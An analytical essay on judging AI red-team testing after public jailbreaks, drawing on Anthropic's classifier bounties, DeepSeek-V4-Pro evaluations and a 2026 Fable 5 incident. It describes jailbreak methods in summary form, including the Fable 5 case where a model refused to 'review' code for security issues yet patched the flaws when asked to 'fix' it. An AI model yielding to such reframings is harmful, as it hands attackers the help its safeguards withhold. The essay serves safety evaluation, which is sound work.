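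In the first trial reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted 183 people as active because each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that this may be too high because they calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports.

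None of the 113 reports had a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant combined several jailbreaks and got six answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged an answer as harmful. The researchers didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but if an attacker had found the same error in a released product, it would have been a jailbreak regardless of which part of the system was at fault.

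Willison was disappointed that the contest aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since one that works on only some questions also exposes a gap. Nine reports of such partial jailbreaks included useful answers to more than six of the ten questions, by the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that many of the best-scoring answers were long and rambling, and that participants had learned to exploit the grading system more than the model.

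The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. In its results post, Anthropic counts 339 people who got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another person's jailbreak borderline universal, because that person had to feed in parts of an answer and rework the prompt for some questions.

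| | First bounty | Public demonstration | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | 183 active participants | 339 people who passed at least one question | Paid bounty participants |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Target | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Eight questions on the same four kinds of weapon |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader, available throughout | Sample questions and marking schemes |
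| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus one borderline | 0 |

The paid testers and the public attacked different systems, so the public's success within a week doesn't mean they found what the testers had missed in two months. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic doesn't specify which version the demonstration used, but it was probably the practical version that Sharma and colleagues describe, which, like the demonstration, was for chemical weapons, or something close to it.

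The bounty's clean result and the demonstration's break wouldn't conflict even if the two systems had been identical and the attackers equally good. By the flat-prior formula, a system that has gone 4,720 hours without a break has a 44% chance of being broken in the next 3,700. And if universal jailbreaks of the prototype had turned up at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty would still have found none about 28% of the time.

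The timing of the four successes is more informative. All four came in the last two of the seven days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to come on any day. Participants needed time to work through the questions in order, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. Participants were probably also learning what the classifiers would block. Whatever the reasons, an hour of attack was more likely to produce a success on day six than on day one, so it would be wrong to assume a constant rate of success per hour.

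#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues later tested a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, needs much less compute, and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. That vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

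This is the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities for any of the systems they tested, but the trial was too small to prove much by itself. Testers of the older design found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time. Testers of the intermediate two-stage system found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and at that rate they would find one or none in a trial of this size nearly half the time. Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence that the successor's design is better, including tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, and I think it probably is. But someone who knows only the headline, "over 1,700 hours and no universal jailbreak", should expect the system to last about another 1,700 hours, with wide uncertainty.

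### What "broken in 24 hours" can mean

The public can spend 1,700 hours on attacks in little more than a day. Over a week, 13,960 users, including people who never got past the first question, spent more than 10,000 hours on Anthropic's demonstration, or over 1,400 hours a day. The bug bounty before Fable 5's launch drew around 1,000 hours in total, which the demonstration's users would have matched in about 17 hours.

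That was only a research demonstration with eight fixed questions. Suppose a popular new model has 50 million users on its first day, and one in 5,000 of them spends 15 minutes trying to get past its safeguards. That comes to 2,500 hours of attempts in one day. If the model has a flaw that takes 5,000 hours to find on average, one full-time tester would need about two and a half years to find it, while 10,000 people who each spend half an hour would, on average, find it in a day.

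Raw hours exaggerate the public's effort, though. Only 2.4% of the demonstration's users passed even one question, and they account for about 3,700 of the hours. That is about 530 hours a day, which is still as much as 13 full-time testers work in a week.

Sometimes a fast break does mean little effort. When the AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, a known team did the work without thousands of other people trying at the same time, so the six hours are a fair measure of difficulty. For a public break, the time since launch measures almost nothing until someone estimates how many people were trying. The successful attacker can't know that number, but the developer can roughly estimate it from its logs, as Anthropic did for both of its trials.

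### What testers have that attackers lack

Besides extra hours, Anderson's Brian had the full source code, dozens of colleagues with PhDs, control of the laboratories that certify software, and information from allied governments. Anderson included these advantages in the 10 million hours. For AI models, it makes more sense to count them separately, as things that make each hour more productive.

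Inside knowledge is part of the difference between testers and attackers. Anthropic described the design of the system to participants in the first bounty. In the later bounties it also gave them sample questions with marking schemes, and found that their submissions improved. Participants in the demonstration got feedback from a grader on whether they had succeeded. Anthropic points out that a real attacker can check the model's answer only by following it, which for a nerve agent is slow, expensive and dangerous.

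Developers also have better models to attack with. Anthropic could use an unrestricted Opus 4.7 to attack Fable 5, while most outsiders have to use a weaker open model or first jailbreak a strong one.

If all this makes one tester hour equivalent to ten public hours, 1,000 tester hours without a jailbreak count as 10,000, and the chance that the public finds none in 10,000 hours rises from 9% to 50%. If one tester hour is equivalent to 100 public hours, the chance is 91%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it must vary a lot between teams. It may be below one for some bounty participants, since experts with automated tools broke an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers that bounty participants had failed to break.

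The developer's biggest advantage is that it can fix flaws. An attacker can use a flaw until the developer notices it, but the developer can then close it for everybody at once, perhaps along with many similar flaws. Anthropic deliberately gave up this advantage in the demonstration by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers based on what those users were doing.

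#### When the attacker has to be lucky every time

The rule that an attacker needs only one flaw also doesn't always hold. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders can win without an invulnerable system by making an attack cost more than it is worth. They can build systems where an attacker has to chain several flaws together, and they can use monitoring to get more chances to catch the attacker during the attack.

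Something similar happens when a harm takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues model a weapon project as a series of steps, each requiring information. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and gets partial information otherwise. If the project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the attacker's chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Their own model is more complicated, and they present it as an illustration because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An attacker could also keep trying at a step where the AI refused. Still, the calculation shows why the contests concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

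### How much the attacker's ability matters

More time and access can't make up for a tester's lack of skill. The largest study of this used AI models as the attackers, because their ability is easier to measure than a person's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used up to four published methods that imitate human jailbreakers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

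Better models were better attackers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Against a given target, success depended on the gap between the two. It declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then dropped quickly once the target was ahead. The researchers describe this with a curve:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The gap is the difference between the log-odds of the two exam scores, where the log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The two constants are medians across most of the targets. The researchers then assume that a human red teamer would score 89.8% on the exam and use the curve to forecast that person's success rate. The forecast is 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against an equally able model, and 11% against a model that scores 95%.

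The forecast has not held so far, at least for experts. The AI Security Institute's experts kept breaking GPT-5.6, though with privileged access, and in the competition the institute held with Gray Swan, models' general ability explained little of how well they resisted attack. Panfilov and colleagues also found exceptions. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, and were left out when the overall trend for targets was fitted. The researchers acknowledge that people apply what they learn from each success to the next request, which their four methods don't do.

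The finding about attackers seems more solid than the one about targets. An attacking model's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. This doesn't establish a cause, but it raises doubts about hiring testers by subject. It fits the suspicion that three biologists with no jailbreaking experience make a weak red team for biology.

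A clean test result also goes out of date. An attacker in December can use an open model released in November, which a red team working in June did not have. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest their existing products whenever a much stronger open model appears. If a hobbyist breaks a six-month-old model using an open model released last week, the original testers can hardly be blamed for missing the jailbreak, but it is fair to ask whether the developer has retested its model.

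## Deciding how much the break should change your opinion of the testing

When a jailbreak makes the news, people who blame the testing tend to reason like this:

1. Someone broke the model.
2. Good testing would have found the flaw.
3. The developer would have fixed any flaw the testers found.
4. So the testing was bad.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. But critics usually show only that someone broke the model, and assume the rest.

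### Checking the premises

Even when the break is confirmed, the other two premises remain uncertain because they are guesses about what would have happened under better testing.

Whether good testing would have found the flaw depends on how hard it was to find. Any competent red team would have tried a prompt that had been on public forums for a year, but it's much less clear that one would have found a flaw that takes specialists months of work. As in Anderson's example, a defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still miss the flaw the attacker finds.

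Developers also don't fix everything their testers find. Some flaws are too minor to justify a delay. Some fixes don't work, and others have unacceptable side effects. Anthropic's prototype classifier, for example, refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable in a product.

These doubts compound. Suppose good testing finds a particular flaw 60% of the time, and the developer fixes 80% of the flaws its testers find. Good testing then prevents the jailbreak only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). The jailbreak will still appear slightly more often than not, even though good testers would probably find the flaw and the developer would probably fix it once they did.

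The conclusion is also vague about whether "the testing" means the testers' work, the time and access the developer gave them, or the decision to release.

### Six causes of a break

A flaw can reach the public in at least six ways, and only one of them is a failure by the testers.

| Cause | Where the fault lies | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers looked for this kind of flaw and missed it | The testers, or whoever gave them too little time | The jailbreak was within their scope and works on the version they attacked |
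| The testers found it and the developer accepted it | The release decision, if the risk was too high | A report from before launch that describes the flaw |
| The testers found it and the developer wrongly thought it was fixed | The engineering, including the check on the fix | The original attack, or a slight variation, works on the released version |
| It was outside the scope | The release decision, if the untested risk was serious | The scope in the system card |
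| The developer introduced it after the testing | The engineering, and the decision to release without a new test | The jailbreak works on the released version but fails on the tested one |
| Nobody knew the method at the time | Nobody, at first | The method first appeared after the testing ended |

A good team with a month to work will miss some rare flaws, so a miss isn't always the testers' fault. It's a worse sign if the flaw was common or the team never tried an obvious kind of attack.

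A developer can reasonably launch a model without fixing a narrow jailbreak that gets it to explain how to pick a lock. Launching would be reckless if testers had found a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help make nerve agents. In both cases the testing worked, because it gave the developer the information needed to make the decision.

Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that nobody knew the method, and it's sometimes true. A red team working in early 2025 could hardly have used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Davies and colleagues didn't describe until 2026. But many jailbreaks that look new recombine old tricks. FAR.AI built its attacks this way, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. If a new wording of an old trick breaks a model, its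 developer can't claim that the method was unknown. Even a new method stops being an excuse once it's public, because the developer can then test its existing products against it.

An outsider can often find out when a method first appeared and whether it was within the scope of the tests. It's harder to tell whether the testers missed a flaw or the developer accepted it, because the answer is in the developer's internal records. Without those records, an outsider can still estimate how likely the break would have been if the testing had been good and how likely if it had been bad.

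### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the testing was inadequate than if it was adequate. A ratio of 1 means the observation should change nobody's mind. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence of inadequate testing, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the testing was adequate. The rule for using it is

odds of inadequacy afterwards = odds of inadequacy before × likelihood ratio

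Suppose someone has read a model's system card and thinks there is a 70% chance that the testing was adequate. The odds that it was inadequate are then 30 to 70. The 70% and the probabilities in the three cases below are invented to show how the method works.

In the first case, someone finds a jailbreak of some kind within a month of release. This happens to nearly every model, so say the probability is 0.95 if the testing was adequate and 0.99 if it wasn't. The ratio is only 1.04, and the chance that the testing was adequate becomes

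(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.99) = 0.665 / 0.962 ≈ 69%

After a break that may have made headlines, the reader's opinion should fall by about one percentage point.

In the second case, someone uses a published method to get serious help with a weapon, and rival models block the same method. Say the probability of this is 0.05 after adequate testing and 0.50 after inadequate testing. The ratio is 10, so the probability that the testing was adequate falls from 70% to 19%.

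In the third case, many people attack the model for a month and nobody breaks it. The probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.2 and the 70% rises to 92%.

The first and third cases are the two possible results of the same month of attacks. A break was about 96% likely beforehand, so it changes your opinion of the testing much less than a surprising month without one would. Anyone whose opinion drops sharply after an ordinary jailbreak should have held the lower opinion already, because the jailbreak was predictable. The third case is good news only if the attacks were heavy and successful attackers would have told someone, so a month without a reported break means very little for a model that hardly anyone uses.

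#### How the answers change with the inputs

People who start with different opinions of the developer will end up with different answers.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any break in a month | 1.04 | 49% | 69% | 90% |
| Severe break by a published method that peers block | 10 | 9% | 19% | 47% |
| No break despite heavy attack | 0.2 | 83% | 92% | 98% |

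A reader who was 90% confident in the testing is still close to 50% confident after the severe break. Staying that confident is stubborn if the 90% came from liking the company, but not if it came from good evidence, such as a detailed system card and a government institute's tests.

For the severe break, the answer depends most on how often such a break happens to well-tested models. If that probability is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the 70% falls to 9%. If it is 0.10, the 70% falls to 32%, and if it is 0.25, to 54%. The probability of a break after inadequate testing matters less, since raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 only lowers the answer from 19% to 11%. The more important probability is hard to estimate. FAR.AI's comparison of four main models helps somewhat, but four models are too few to distinguish 0.02 from 0.10.

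The answer for an ordinary break depends much less on the probabilities assumed. Even if adequate testing kept a model free of every kind of jailbreak for a month one time in five, which is generous given the record, an ordinary break would lower the probability that the testing was adequate only from 70% to 65%.

A critic can make a break sound extraordinary by adding irrelevant detail, but the detail isn't evidence about the testing. A student finding a universal jailbreak on a Tuesday is less probable than a student finding one on any day, but it's less probable by the same factor whether the testing was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

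### Which features make a break informative

A feature of a break is informative if it's much rarer among well-tested models than among badly tested ones. Five features are especially informative, roughly in this order.

1. **An old method.** If the method was public before the release, the testers only had to look it up and try it. By FAR.AI's estimate, a person could find some of the parts it used in about 15 minutes of searching. Good testers do this routinely.
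2. **Low cost.** A paid team with weeks to work should find most of what an amateur can find in an hour. This feature is harder to establish than the age of the method, because the number of failed attempts is often unknown.
3. **Breadth.** Testers who try a universal jailbreak will probably notice that it works, whichever task they are working on. They will notice a narrow one only if they happen to pick the right task.
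4. **A central harm.** Developers have more reason to test for biological weapons than for rude poems, so a failure there is more surprising after good testing. It ranks below breadth because determined experts still sometimes get past well-tested safeguards against the worst harms.
5. **Contradiction of a published claim.** This can be enough to show that the testing didn't support what the developer announced. It comes last because it depends so much on the announcement. A developer with poor testers may have claimed nothing, and one with excellent testers may have a boastful marketing department.

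Each of the first four counts for more if rival models resist the same attack, since that shows a defence was available. This is the idea behind FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. It is much less useful to judge the testing by how soon after launch the break came or how shocking the screenshot looks.

The features overlap, so you can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose an old method has a ratio of 5 and a low cost has a ratio of 4. Multiplying them gives 20, which would lower the 70% to 10%. But copying an old method is almost always cheap, so the low cost adds very little evidence beyond the method's age. If it adds none, the ratio stays at 5 and the 70% falls to 32%.

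### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: a strong case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. People can use it through DeepSeek's service, or download its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run it themselves. Less than three weeks after the release, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported an evaluation, done for FAR.AI, of the model's safeguards.

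The model refused every harmful request that was made plainly. But a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. It required an estimated 15 minutes of effort from the attacker. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

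Struppek and colleagues don't report how many requests they made or how they graded the answers. But the success rates are so high that correcting ordinary grading errors could hardly make the result good for DeepSeek.

The break has four of the five features. The method was old, it cost almost nothing, it worked in every domain tested, and those domains include the most serious harms. The model is also capable enough for the break to matter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by a US government centre that evaluates AI models, puts its general capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. That is roughly the level of the best models in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with stronger weapons safeguards.

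Suppose a break like this has a probability of 0.01 after adequate testing and 0.50 after inadequate testing. These figures are also invented, but they seem fair for a public jailbreak of the previous model that works unchanged on the new one. The break is then 50 times as likely after inadequate testing, so a reader who began 70% confident that the testing was adequate should end about 4% confident.

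#### What remains unknown about DeepSeek's testing

DeepSeek has published little about whether anyone tried to jailbreak the model before release. Its technical documentation (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but has no section on safety testing. The evaluations in the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents, Chinese writing, search and office work, but not attacks on the safeguards. In the report, DeepSeek calls the release a "preview version", which may explain some gaps, but anyone could download the preview.

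Several of the six causes therefore remain possible, and the only one that doesn't fit is that nobody knew the method. DeepSeek may have left jailbreaks out of its testing, its testers may have found this one and the company accepted it, or engineers may have tried to fix it and failed. The model's refusals of plain requests suggest that someone worked on its safety and probably tested it on such requests.

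DeepSeek's best defence would be that the weights are public, so a skilled person can remove the refusal training altogether, and making the model harder to jailbreak might achieve little. But removing the training takes expertise, and running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes expensive hardware, whereas the public jailbreak took 15 minutes. Struppek and colleagues carried out every attack through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added classifiers. They also point out that nobody can patch copies already downloaded, which is a reason to test more before releasing weights.

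The break is strong evidence that whatever testing took place was not good enough to justify relying on the model's safeguards. It's weaker evidence about the testers, because their findings may have been ignored or there may have been no testers at all. DeepSeek's documentation makes no claims about jailbreak resistance for the break to contradict. The results apply only to the version available in May. NVIDIA lists a later version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which could be better or worse.

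### Outcome bias

Someone who understands likelihood ratios can still put the wrong numbers into them because they already know the outcome. One cause psychologists have studied is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing new about the decision.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Across the seven matched pairs, the students rated decisions with good results 0.70 points higher on average.

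The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias as a group.

In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between gambles, knowing that a fair roulette wheel would settle the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the same choice about 10 points higher when it paid off.

In a third experiment, students preferred a person who had reasoned worse but been luckier. They imagined someone choosing which of two decks to draw a card from for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the person drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a losing draw than after a win, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. But of the 29 students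 who read that the person lost both times, 12 became less willing to let that person choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read that the person won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

The original medical experiment was small. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated its heart-operation cases online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap in ratings between successful and failed operations was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64, with a wide margin of error.

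Outcome bias can easily affect how people judge a red team, too. Two developers might run identical tests, accept the same small risk and launch on the same day. If a hobbyist then jailbreaks one model by luck and nobody jailbreaks the other, the bias would lead people to call the first developer careless and the second responsible.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. It affects the estimate of how likely good testers were to find a flaw.

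*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Some weren't told the result, while others were told that one of the four had happened, which was usually false. One group that wasn't told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among students told that the British had won. Being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled the odds.

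Telling people to disregard the result barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess how others who didn't know the result had answered, and knowing the result raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Someone who asks what a red team should have expected before launch is in a similar position to the students in the third experiment.

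The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Similarly, after someone jailbreaks a model in Korean, readers of its system card can see a line about testing only in English as an obvious warning, though at launch it was one of a dozen gaps.

Hindsight could distort the likelihood ratio quite a lot. Suppose adequate testing had a 50% chance of catching a flaw and inadequate testing had a 10% chance. The probability of the break is then 50% after adequate testing and 90% after inadequate testing, so the 70% prior probability that the testing was adequate should fall to 56%. If hindsight doubles the estimated odds that adequate testing would have caught the flaw, the 50% chance of catching it becomes 67%, and the final answer drops to 46%.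 Someone who makes this mistake will conclude that the testing was probably inadequate, even though the correct calculation still slightly favours the developer.

The size of the effect is uncertain because attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all comparisons. The other failure may be the same study under another title, since it also dealt with depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words. Many experiments with other designs have found hindsight bias, so it's probably real,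 but the evidence doesn't justify treating the doubling as a constant.

Baron and Hershey suggest going back over a bad decision from the point of view of the person who made it, but Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that people can't easily forget what they know. A safer check is to give the testing records to a competent person who hasn't heard about the break, and ask how likely a serious jailbreak was and where it would come from. If the jailbreak is famous, such a person may be hard to find. The next best thing is to estimate, before reading how the jailbreak works, the chance that good testers would have missed the flaw.

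### When a break is fair evidence

A developer could misuse this research by dismissing every criticism as outcome bias. Participants in the main experiments had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. People judging a red team from outside seldom have nearly that much information, so a later jailbreak can be evidence for them about the quality of the testing.

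Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are reasonable evidence about a decision when the person judging it can't see what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. If a bad outcome is all anyone knows, they think it reasonable to start by assuming that someone made a bad decision. They give space-shuttle accidents as an example.

A break should therefore change your opinion more when the developer has disclosed less. OpenAI disclosed that the AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, so another one found by similar experts adds little new information. DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about attacks on V4-Pro's safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on FAR.AI's results. If DeepSeek thinks those results make its testing look worse than it was, it can publish its records.

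Repeated breaks are better evidence than single ones. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each draw gives some information about the rest. If each break has a likelihood ratio of 2, the first lowers the 70% to 54%, the second to 37% and the third to 23%. This assumes that the breaks are independent, so three rewordings of one prompt should count as roughly one break. Even if they are independent, ten ordinary breaks with a ratio of 1.04 each would only lower the 70% to about 61%.

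DeepSeek's record is worse than a series of ordinary breaks. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that a later version, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

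These tests used different prompts and different models, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards were getting better or worse. They aren't independent either, since DeepSeek may have carried the same weaknesses from one model to the next. But that makes the later breaks harder to excuse, because DeepSeek released V4-Pro after more than a year of public notice that common jailbreaks worked on its models.

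## A worked case: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with an order that led the company to switch the model off. Anthropic had published its test results at launch and later described the jailbreak and the fix, so outsiders know more about this case than about most. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's account of the redeployment.

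| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners. |
| Within days | Pliny the Liberator posts screenshots and claims to have jailbroken Fable 5. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic shuts them down. |
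| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier. |
| 1 September | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1, which it allows to look for flaws in source code. |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it ended access for everyone.

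Pliny's claim needs little more discussion, because outsiders can't tell from the screenshots which safeguards failed, if any did, and because the government acted on Amazon's report.

### Where the accounts conflict

Journalists disagree about whom Amazon told first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Jassy then happened to mention the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's most advanced models. But the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that the researchers went to the Commerce Department before telling Anthropic. Three days after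 the order, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan give the more detailed version. It draws partly on people familiar with Amazon, who would want the company to look considerate towards a business in which it has invested at least $13 billion. The Miami Herald article gives no source for its sequence of events, and it dates the handover of the report to 12 June, a day after Jassy's calls. Which version is right affects how much time Anthropic had to respond, but not any judgement of the tests before launch.

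It's also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The two sides also dispute how the negotiations went. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the talks went on for hours early that Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Nobody could have fixed the problem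 properly in 90 minutes. The accounts are consistent if Amodei spent the talks arguing that there was nothing serious to fix, which is roughly what both sides describe.

The order is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was, because the administration had other worries about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's method. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

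### What Amazon's researchers did

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic showed it. Moussouris describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it wrote patches. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

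A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could search for flaws by asking the model to fix them. No public description of the jailbreak goes beyond this.

Anthropic's description changed slightly over the month. On the night of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only the identification of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions test scripts but no exploit. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same thing, since a script that proves a patch works usually has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched code. Someone would have to read the script to know how close it came to a usable attack.

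#### Had Anthropic forbidden it?

Most of what Amazon got from Fable 5 was benign or low-risk work under the four categories of use that Anthropic published in July. The classifiers block such work only as a safety margin, so on this view Fable 5 let through something Anthropic would ideally have allowed.

The demonstration exploit is harder to excuse, because developing exploits falls in the high-risk category that Anthropic intends to block. Anthropic still describes everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. That could be right if the script only crashed a test program, but it isn't obvious from the categories, which Anthropic hadn't yet published when Amazon ran its tests.

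#### Did it give attackers anything new?

Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reports that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak falls into the bottom band of Anthropic's severity scale.

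Anthropic had an obvious stake in this result. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Amazon's tests found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried. That would be much better evidence because Amazon's team raised the concern in the first place, but the report is secondhand and Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

Figures in the Anthropic system card make the result plausible. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the known vulnerabilities in one set of tasks, and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. The gap was much wider in turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, where Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The underlying model's large advantage is therefore in building attacks, and a method that gets help only with finding and patching flaws does not get most of that advantage.

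### What the testers had done before launch

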